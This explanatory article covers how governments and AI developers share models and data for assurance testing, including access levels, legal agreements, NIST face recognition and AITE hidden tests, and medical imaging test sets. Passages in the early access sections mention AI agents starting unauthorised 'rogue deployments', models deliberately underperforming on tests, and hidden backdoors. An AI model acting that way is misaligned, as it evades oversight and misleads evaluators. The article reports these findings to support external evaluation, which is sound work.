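# Public-private partnerships for AI assurance: how governments and developers share models and test data

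## What governments and AI developers each hold, and how they share it

In public-private partnerships for AI assurance, governments and AI developers share models, data and specialists with each other to test the developers' systems. AI assurance means measuring and checking an AI system so that others have grounds to trust claims about it. Much of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Some evaluations measure a model's abilities, such as finding flaws in software. Others measure its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account checks that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Many of the partnerships concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

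Developers test their own models and publish many of the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why outsiders may still doubt those results. A company may fail to foresee risks outside its expertise, and its profit from the release puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. People who read only the published report usually cannot tell under what conditions a test ran or whether the company left out a bad result. For instance, a developer might report scores only with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

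A detailed description of a safeguard also helps those who want to defeat it, so publishing everything would not solve this. The usual solution is to let an outside body see confidential material. Private evaluators do some of this work, as do two national testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or the US centre). CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

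### What each side holds

Developers hold the weights of their models, including models they have not released. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers can also read a model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer, even where customers see only a summary. They also keep usage logs, incident records and the results of their own tests.

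Unreleased models matter because companies use them internally, sometimes long before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Developers also hold data on how people use their models. Under a memorandum with the UK government, Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on such data, is to inform policy on AI in the economy.

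Governments hold classified knowledge, and without it a developer may not know which of a model's answers are dangerous. They also hold protected records, such as identity photographs and patient files, that privacy rules prevent most companies from obtaining. They can use this material to build hidden test sets, which developers never see and so cannot train on or tune to. Governments also employ specialists. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) identifies cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as areas where government testers bring deep expertise. Unlike private evaluators, governments can also legislate.

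### Levels of access

Testers can learn more about a system when the developer gives them more access to it. Each row of the table shows a level of access that lets testers answer a question they couldn't answer with the access in the row above.

| Access | What the tester gets | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers use it | Does the product, as sold, comply with this harmful request? |
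| Reduced-safeguard model | A version without some or all of its safeguards | Would the model have the skill to help if its safeguards failed? |
| Visible reasoning | The text the model writes on the way to an answer | Did the model lack the skill, or did it refuse or underperform? |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model on the tester's own examples | Can a little extra training bring out a dormant ability? |
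| Weights | The model's internal numbers and its activity as it runs | Is there a hidden flaw that no test prompt has set off? |
| Internal documents | Training records, test results, incident reports | Does the developer's own evidence support its public claims? |

Testers who can only send queries and read the replies have black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compared this to judging a program without reading or changing its source code. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Test sets should be kept hidden because a developer who knows the questions can correct the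 model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Testers can miss a dangerous reply even with a well-chosen prompt. If a model gives that reply once in 1,000 tries, a tester who sends the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Some developers have let testers see log-probabilities, which express how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Testers can often use these to estimate the rate of a bad reply without having to observe one.

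*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats plain queries as the minimum access an audit needs, because they show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the case for deeper access, since one harmful reply proves that a danger is real, but many harmless replies are much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

A test that finds no problems is more informative when the model's safeguards have been reduced. Anthropic gave government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully guarded, which let them develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. The US centre also often receives models with reduced safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards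 and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company also let the UK institute's testers read the reasoning of the monitor models that watch for misuse, and it turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers have neither advantage. Failures found this way are worth fixing, but an ordinary criminal would have more difficulty finding them than the testers did.

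*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers gain from deeper levels of access. Reasoning traces help them distinguish a refusal or a deliberately poor performance from a real limit of ability, at least when the written reasoning reflects what drives the answer. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not erased. If a short course of further training restores an ability, the earlier low score understated what the model could do. With the weights, testers can calculate which change to an input would most raise the chance of a harmful reply, instead of guessing as black-box testers must. They can also alter the model's internal activity directly, or look in it for patterns that accompany deception.

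Each step down the table also gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak or misuse. A model with reduced safeguards could help a tester plan a cyberattack, and log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access to the internals of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had proposed a compromise in which testers run any analysis they like on the developer's servers, through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

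Internal documents are at the bottom of the table, but they are a separate kind of access more than a deeper one. Testers cannot find out what the developer's own staff found just by probing a model, and Charnock and colleagues argue that access to a model and information about it cannot replace each other. The amount of information developers share has varied widely. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October 2026. The difference shows in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had a private version of the company's report and extensive internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic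 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Short testing periods limit what outside testers can learn from the access they get. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) draws a general rule from professional auditing that an auditor without a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues turn the same idea into a scale of four levels. At the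 top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They placed the best current practice on the first level and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

### Legal instruments

Governments obtain access through four main instruments, and these differ in who may walk away and who owns the findings.

Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months. The memorandum is a voluntary statement of intent with no legal force, so either side can stop without penalty. It does not specify who owns the test results or who may publish them. A separate research memorandum, announced at the same time in UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, provides for shared data and joint publications.

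A cooperative research and development agreement is a contract for joint research between a US federal body and an outside partner. Under NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a guidance page the agency still updates, NIST may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the partner. NIST's general template, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), lets either side leave on 30 days' written notice. Both sides may use the data the project produces, and each keeps the inventions of its own staff, with a free licence for the government. The template predates the agreements with AI developers, and an appendix can change its terms for a particular partner.

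Before either side publishes, the other has 30 days to check for trade secrets and unpatented inventions. A company cannot use this review to veto a conclusion it dislikes. But NIST may not release a partner's proprietary information without written consent unless the law requires it, so the public may see a finding based on that information without the supporting evidence.

Under a procurement contract, the government is a paying customer. US federal agencies can normally end a contract for their own convenience, while a supplier that stops early is in breach. Data-rights clauses determine who may use the results. A government can also make testing a condition of sale. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Under the UK's memorandum with Google DeepMind, by contrast, taking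 part neither helps nor harms the company's bids for public contracts.

A statute binds developers whether they agree or not. In 2024, while California's governor was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill he later vetoed, TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the bill's penalties with the lack of any for breaking a voluntary memorandum. A company can escape a statute only by leaving the market or by changing the law, in parliament or in court. The statute also determines which authority receives the findings and how much of them it must keep confidential.

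The specific terms of an agreement can matter more than the type of instrument, as METR's private agreements of 2026 show. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies had no right to approve the public text, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before clearing its own information for release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted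 material, so the public knows that evidence is missing but cannot check METR's conclusions against it.

### Origins in 2023

The present arrangements for frontier models go back to two sets of voluntary promises. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The companies promised to share information with governments and to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, but Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. In November 2023,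 ten countries and the European Union met leading developers at a summit at Bletchley Park in England to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that governments had a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations before and after release. The UK launched its institute there, and a minister told the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first US agreements, which were memoranda OpenAI and Anthropic signed with what is now the US centre.

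Neither set of promises specified which models or records a developer must hand over, who may publish the results, or what must happen if the results are bad. Governments and companies have settled these points case by case. To compare the cases, it helps to ask what each side shared, on what terms, what the testing found, and what the developer or the government changed as a result.

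## Face recognition: testing company software on hidden government photographs

NIST, the US standards agency, was testing company software on hidden government data long before the commitments of 2023. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), has included searches for a face in a database since 2002 (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). The arrangement requires little trust because developers don't have to reveal their methods and the government doesn't have to release its photographs.

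### How a test runs

A developer adapts its software to a programming interface that NIST specifies. It then compiles the software, which hides the source code, and sends the file to NIST. NIST runs the file on its own computers against photographs that the developer never sees, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Developers agree to publication when they enter, so a company cannot suppress poor results. Entry is free and open worldwide, although each company pays to adapt its own software.

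Since 2017 developers have been able to enter the one-to-one tests, which compare two photographs, at any time but no more than once every four months. From autumn 2019 NIST (2019) also ran its one-to-many tests continuously. These tests search a whole database and were open only to developers whose software had already done well in the one-to-one tests.

The main set for the 2018 search tests held 26.6 million police booking photographs of 12.3 million people. For a study published in 2019, NIST also used photographs from border crossings, visa applications and applications for immigration benefits. The border photographs are of lower quality because officers take them quickly and in poor conditions.

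Companies gain a comparison they cannot make themselves. In IAPP's *This little known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, Patrick Grother of NIST said that vendors generally have no idea how their accuracy compares with a rival's. Companies also gain publicity. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French biometrics company, announced "top performance" in the latest search test and called this proof of its leadership, although NIST says that a good result is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The government and other customers learn which products work before they buy any.

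### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares two templates and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software treats two photographs as showing the same person if their score is at or above that threshold.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. A higher threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a developer can make either rate look good by letting the other get worse. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST holds one rate constant and measures the other.

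Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. At a passport gate the software compares a traveller with a single photograph, so a random impostor has a one in a million chance of getting through. Now suppose police search a gallery of one million people for someone who isn't in it. The software makes a million comparisons, so it returns one false match on average. If the comparisons are independent, about 63% of such searches will return at least one innocent person. With a gallery of 12 million, each search returns an average of 12 false matches.

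Some search algorithms do better than this multiplication suggests, because they can use the rest of the gallery to correct their scores. In the 2019 study, the false positive rates of several algorithms hardly changed with the size of the gallery.

Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the right person. If the person is not in the database, all 50 candidates are wrong, and a correct result depends on the reviewer rejecting every one.

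### The 2018 report on search accuracy

For the 2018 report, Grother and colleagues tested 127 algorithms from about 40 developers. They also repeated an earlier test exactly, with the same photographs and a gallery of 1.6 million people, so any change in the results had to come from the software. NIST had published the earlier results in 2014 for algorithms it received in October 2013.

| What counts as a failure | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
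|---|---|---|
| The right person is not the first candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person is not among the first 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person scores below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The strict threshold is one at which only 1 in 1,000 searches for an absent person returns anybody.

At least 28 developers now had software that beat the best algorithm of 2013. Progress had been much slower between 2010 and 2014, when the failure rate fell only from 5% to 4%, according to ASIS International's *Good with Faces* (2019). Grother and colleagues attributed the later improvement to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning suited to images, which had almost entirely replaced the older methods. The networks came out of wider research, so NIST's tests account for only part of the improvement, but they may have sped up the networks' adoption. Developers received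 technical feedback after a first round in February 2018, and by June some had cut their misses by up to a factor of five.

The best algorithms failed in 0.2% of searches, a figure that IAPP mistakenly reported as the rate for all the algorithms. Across the industry, failure rates in a given scenario ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, and Grother and colleagues advised against deploying some developers' software.

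Even the best algorithms did much worse when they had to avoid false positives in a large gallery. With 12 million people in the gallery and the strict threshold, the most accurate algorithm missed 10.7% of the people it should have found. It usually ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to separate that person from a lookalike. A detective with time to look through a list can tolerate this, but a licensing office that checks tens of thousands of photographs a day for duplicate identities can't, because it has staff to review only the strongest matches.

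Ageing also increased errors, which grew steadily with the time between the two photographs. The best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.32% of searches after two years and 1.6% after 18 years. One weaker algorithm failed in 2.1% and 15.4% of searches over the same intervals.

### The 2019 report on demographic differences

The 2018 report left out differences between groups of people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Only the police photographs came with a record of race. The other sets recorded country of birth, so the researchers chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

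They used the same threshold for every group, because nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies had instead set a different threshold for each group so that their false match rates were equal, which hides the difference that a traveller or suspect would experience.

False positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were higher for children and the elderly.

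Several algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the faces in a developer's training data affect these rates, although Grother and colleagues did not try to establish causes.

A false positive that unlocks a phone for a stranger is a security problem for the owner, but one in a police search may lead to an accusation against the wrong person. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) highlights the risk of accusation for African American women, who had higher false positive rates when NIST searched 1.6 million FBI booking photographs.

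The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents vendors, read the same report as confirmation that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the media had suggested. The results partly support this. Some search algorithms, including one from IDEMIA, had no detectable difference in false positives, and one from NEC was among the most accurate that NIST had tested. Grother and colleagues also complained that critics often cited studies of software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising someone. But most of the algorithms they tested did show differences, and a fair algorithm helps only the customers who choose it.

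NIST had been sending developers data on demographic differences since 2017, hoping they would reduce the differences. Grother and colleagues conceded that the tests mainly gave developers an incentive to reduce false negatives overall. They planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. NIST's leaderboard now links to charts of false match rates by country of birth, age and sex.

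### Results in 2026

Both reports describe software that is now old. In a June 2026 presentation, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. He also gave ten current algorithms a photograph of himself in full profile, and they found his 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people.

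By March 2026 developers had entered more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. With the false match rate fixed at one in a million, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs, which are of modest quality, had a false non-match rate of 1.08%, meaning it recognised nearly 99% of genuine pairs. The leaders included QazSmartVision, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics.

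In August 2026, IDEMIA reported placing first in every police photograph scenario of the search test, including one with a gallery of 12 million. The company had also cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). NIST now scores this test by the share of people missed when 3 in 1,000 searches for someone not in the gallery return a match, as Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains. This setting is looser than the strict one used in 2018, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

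Grother thinks a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is recent enough, and the new one is genuine and of decent quality. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children's faces and injuries, and the software still can't tell twins apart.

Error rates also still differ between demographic groups, so software can become much more accurate overall while making most of its remaining mistakes with particular groups. In Grother's chart for one recent algorithm, which covers men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold, the software falsely matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

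### What hidden photographs prevent, and what they cannot show

Because the photographs are hidden, developers cannot train their software on them. Testers of medical AI withhold patient data for the same reason. A developer could still submit many versions and keep the best, but this would be slow because each version must go through NIST, with a four-month wait between attempts. Using the same photographs and threshold for every company also prevents companies from choosing conditions that favor their own product.

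Companies choose whether to submit software for testing, and in 2018 several that claimed to offer face recognition did not. The software they submit is a prototype and may differ from what a customer can buy or what an agency installed years ago.

Developers and independent researchers cannot inspect a hidden test set for mistakes. NIST (2021) removed unsuitable images from its police photographs, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the subject. Every algorithm's miss rate fell as a result, because some of the earlier misses had been caused by faults in the test.

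More importantly, a test on stored photographs leaves out the camera, the lighting, the behaviour of the person in front of it and the judgement of the official who reviews the result. Critics had argued that the results of NIST's tests on good photographs would not hold in everyday conditions. Grother and colleagues replied in 2019 that they had found demographic differences even in high-quality images, and that their border photographs were a harder test. They also pointed out that agencies such as the FBI had worked to make their photographs meet a standard, so good images are realistic for some uses. Their reply answers part of the criticism, but they had used no video surveillance or internet images, and they advised operators to measure the accuracy of their own system on their own photographs.

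### The question of consent

The people in these photographs were applying for a visa, crossing a border or under arrest, and most had little practical choice about being photographed. The objection is that the government reuses their photographs to test software without asking them, and that companies profit from it. The burden also falls disproportionately on migrants and people with an arrest record.

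Grother and colleagues state that all four of their photograph sets came from authorised travel, immigration or law enforcement processes. That addresses the agencies' right to take the photographs, but not whether anyone consented to their use in tests.

The design of the tests limits the harm. Developers never receive the hidden photographs, and NIST did not let them use the photographs to retrain their software. However, NIST also has a separate database of booking photographs that the public can download, and the 2018 report prints examples from it.

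It is less clear that the tests need photographs of people who never agreed to their use. Ten thousand volunteers would provide about 50 million pairs of different people, enough for a rough estimate of a false match rate of one in a million. But it would be hard to recruit enough volunteers for a gallery of 12 million, and measuring how accuracy differs by country, age and sex requires many people in every group. The people whom the software most often confuses with others are among those who benefit from such measurements, if developers and buyers act on them.

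### Hidden tests for other kinds of AI

In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends the method to other kinds of model. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, separately from the US centre's work on frontier models. NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how leading models perform on them. Model providers learn how their model compares with others on data that it cannot have seen in training.

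Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the rules may apply, although NIST will take very few new tests and models in the first phase. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. It will publish results under the models' names, as in the face recognition tests.

The first three tasks involve images. In one, the model looks at a measurement from a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor structure that traps electrons, and gives the probability that it shows no dot, one dot or two. In another, it decides whether a list of genetic variants correctly describes an image of DNA sequencing data. In the third, it decides whether three frames from a video show a public safety event.

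The evaluation period began in August 2026. By then, NIST's *AITE Test Results* had listed scores for one unnamed example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes it only as an open-source model from autumn 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | Hidden data | Example model's score | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
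| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (mean squared error) | At most 0.22, by giving each answer a probability of one third |
| Genetic variants | 10,000 images | 0.56 (average error rate) | 0.50, by always giving the same answer |
| Public safety events | 3,000 sets of three frames | 0.07 (weighted errors) | 1, by always answering no |

On the first two tasks, the model did worse than it would have by ignoring the images. The third result looks much better. The model missed about 7% of the events and must have raised no false alarms, because NIST weighted them so heavily that a single one would have added at least 0.66 to the score. The videos were scripted, though, and real emergencies may be harder to recognise. Because it has so few tests, NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests.

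Leading companies may be less willing to join AITE than the face recognition tests. A face recognition developer can give NIST a compiled file that runs on an ordinary server and reveals little about how the software works. The developer of a large closed model would have to give NIST the weights, or NIST would have to send its hidden questions to the developer's servers, where the company could record them.

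## Medical AI: testing on patient data held back from developers

A medical AI model may work well in the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and their reasons for ordering a scan, and a model can learn local details that have nothing to do with disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom funded national collections of chest scans and withheld part of each collection from developers for testing.

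### Why models fail at new hospitals

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test detects. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity on its developer's data and 80% at other hospitals. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, it misses 50 in the developer's data and 200 at the other hospitals. The developer could not discover this gap by testing the model on scans set aside from its own data, because those scans come from the same hospitals as the ones used for training.

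Some early COVID models did much worse than this on outside data. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested several on a popular public collection of chest X-rays, and all had an AUC above 0.93. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' performance fell steeply on X-rays from other sources, including hospitals in Leeds. Their predictions were often based on bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy patches that COVID causes in the lungs.

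*Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) tested a well-known model, COVID-Net, on X-rays from Emory Hospital in the US, where it detected 61.4% of infections. The model also found COVID in 55.3% of X-rays in a collection that predates the pandemic. A second model, CoroNet, found it in only 1.3% of them.

A poor score on outside data may also mean that the task is impossible. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence*, the program CAD4COVID-XRay had an AUC of only 0.60 on 3,231 people. But a radiologist who read 315 of the X-rays flagged 30% of the infected people and 27% of the uninfected, which is hardly better than chance. He saw nothing wrong in 65% of the X-rays from infected people, so most of these infections probably left no visible sign. Without the radiologist's results, the program would have looked worse than it was.

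### How MIDRC collects and divides its scans

The main US collection is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which began in August 2020. The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, a federal agency, funds it and the University of Chicago hosts it, according to *MIDRC-MetricTree*, a paper on choosing performance measures for medical AI. Three professional societies lead the work: the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The collection passed 100,000 imaging studies in 2022, according to RSNA's *MIDRC 100k Image Studies*. It has since gained other federal funding and is expanding into cancer, according to *The Medical Imaging Data Resource Center (MIDRC)*, a page from OHIF, the project that makes MIDRC's image viewer.

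Hospitals volunteer their scans, and RSNA gives them selection criteria, data-sharing agreements and tools for removing patients' identities, according to RSNA's *Medical Imaging Data Resource Center (MIDRC)*. Before sending any data, the hospitals remove the details listed in the "safe harbor" rule of US privacy law, such as names and record numbers. They keep the time between events, so a researcher can see that a scan took place two days after a COVID test without learning either date. MIDRC then checks the quality of the images and puts the records into a common format.

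MIDRC releases the scans of about 80% of patients to the public and permanently withholds the other 20%. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how it assigns patients to the two groups. All of a patient's scans go into the same group, including any that arrive later. Otherwise, a developer could train a model on one of a patient's scans and MIDRC could unknowingly test it on another.

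New patients are sorted into groups that share the same hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, a computer randomly assigns four patients to the open part for every one to the hidden part. This method, called stratified sampling, keeps the two parts alike in combinations of traits as well as in each trait. For instance, both parts should have the same share of Asian women in their thirties with COVID.

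Baughan and colleagues tried the method 2,000 times on a batch of 5,000 patients, 27.7% of whom were Black. The share of Black patients in the hidden part typically differed from 27.7% by about 0.4 percentage points. With a simple random split, it would typically have differed by about 1.3 points.

Stratified sampling doesn't help with very small groups. The batch included only 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and the method balanced this group no better than chance. The hidden part received three or four of them, far too few to show whether a model works for the group. MIDRC can get more only by collecting more scans.

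MIDRC divides each hospital's patients between the open and hidden sets, so the hidden scans come from the same hospitals as the open ones. For a model trained on the open scans, a test on the hidden ones can show whether it has merely memorised its training data, but may not show how well it would work at a new hospital. The test is better for models trained on data from elsewhere. Baughan and colleagues say that MIDRC will vary the mix of patients to check that models generalise. Keeping some hospitals entirely out of the open set would be a more direct check.

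### Testing an algorithm and the role of the FDA

To test an algorithm, MIDRC plans to draw a random sample of hidden scans matched to the algorithm's purpose and intended patients. The developer will receive only summary scores, so it cannot use repeated tests to tune the algorithm to particular scans.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease from scans as a medical device. MIDRC (2023) promotes the hidden set as "lowering the barrier to AI validation for FDA submissions", and Baughan's co-authors include two FDA scientists. This does not commit the agency to accepting the results. Baughan and colleagues say only that such tests could speed up the clinical use of new algorithms if regulators accept them. Developers still have a reason to want this evidence, because in 2026 the agency refused to exempt some AI devices from part of its review before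 sale, according to BioWorld's *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*.

MIDRC does not appear to have published any test on the permanently hidden set. It has published results from competitions that used a separate pool of scans, which it withheld only until each competition ended. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which algorithms rated the severity of COVID in chest X-rays from 0 to 24. Entrants sent in their software, and the organisers ran it on 814 X-rays that the entrants never saw. Three radiologists had rated each X-ray, and the organisers used the median of their ratings as the correct answer.

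The best of the nine algorithms scored 0.885 for agreement with the median of three radiologist ratings. The measure, quadratic-weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between individual radiologists was lower, at 0.68 to 0.74. This doesn't prove that the algorithm was better than a radiologist, because the median varies less than a single rating and so is easier to agree with.

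The funder offered $50,000 in prizes, and MIDRC offered to help the top two entrants with the FDA's process. But winners had to publish their algorithms to collect the money, which suits a university team better than a company with a product to sell.

### The UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database

The National Health Service (NHS) began building its own collection, the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID), in May 2020. By February 2022 it had more than 60,000 images from over 27 hospital trusts, according to NHS England's *NCCID case study setting standards for testing artificial intelligence*. Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, explain that it assigns patients at random to an open or a hidden part, without sorting them by age, race and other traits as MIDRC does. Digital Health (2021) reported that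 the hidden part held about half of the data, a much larger share than MIDRC's.

In 2021 NHSX, then the health service's technology unit, invited companies and researchers to have their COVID models tested on the hidden part at NHSX's expense. Under the terms of NHSX's *Performance Assessment Call*, the developer installed its software on NHSX's cloud system and then lost access while outside assessors ran it. The assessors set the performance criteria in advance, and the developer could influence them only by specifying what the product was for. The process was to take 12 to 16 weeks. The developer could submit the resulting report as evidence to the UK's medical device regulator, whose approval it still needed.

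NHS England says it tested five models, from a research team, a global company and three start-ups. Faculty's *Accelerating the adoption of safe AI in the NHS* gives the number as four. Faculty, an AI company, had helped to build the database and then led the assessors. The assessors measured how accurately each model detected COVID, whether accuracy varied by age, sex and ethnicity, and how well the model worked with different scanners and with patients who had other illnesses.

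NHS England sent the results to the developers and released the testing tools, but its public account includes no scores. NHSX's head of imaging had told Digital Health that the aim was to check companies' claims and so reassure NHS buyers. Unpublished results can reassure buyers only if developers share them, and a developer with a bad result has little reason to do so. NIST, by contrast, publishes every face recognition result under the developer's name.

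Developers might have refused to take part on NIST's terms. *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19* describes a plan to compare several companies' products on patients in Malawi and Zambia. Many companies had already withdrawn their COVID software from sale. Two agreed to a test, provided the published results did not reveal which company received which score.

### Published results for models trained on the UK data

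Academic researchers have published scores for models they trained on the open part of the UK database. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten published model designs on 20,515 of its X-rays. They left out every X-ray from the Leeds area so that they could test the models on a hospital not used in training. The table shows the results for Xception Net, which performed best on both outside collections.

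| Test data | X-rays | Share with COVID | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCCID scans not used in training | 824 | 33% | 69% | 0.75 |
| Leeds hospitals | 11,204 | 16% | 65% | 0.78 |
| A hospital in Granada, Spain | 852 | 50% | 30% | 0.71 |

The model did about as well in Leeds as on the database used to develop it, but missed 70% of cases in Spain. Its AUC fell much less than its sensitivity. This suggests that the model could still distinguish Spanish patients with COVID from those without it fairly well, but gave Spanish patients lower scores, so fewer passed the fixed cut-off for a positive result. A hospital could recover some of the missed cases by lowering the cut-off, but this would also cause more false alarms. The Spanish data also used a different definition of a COVID case, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the hospital.

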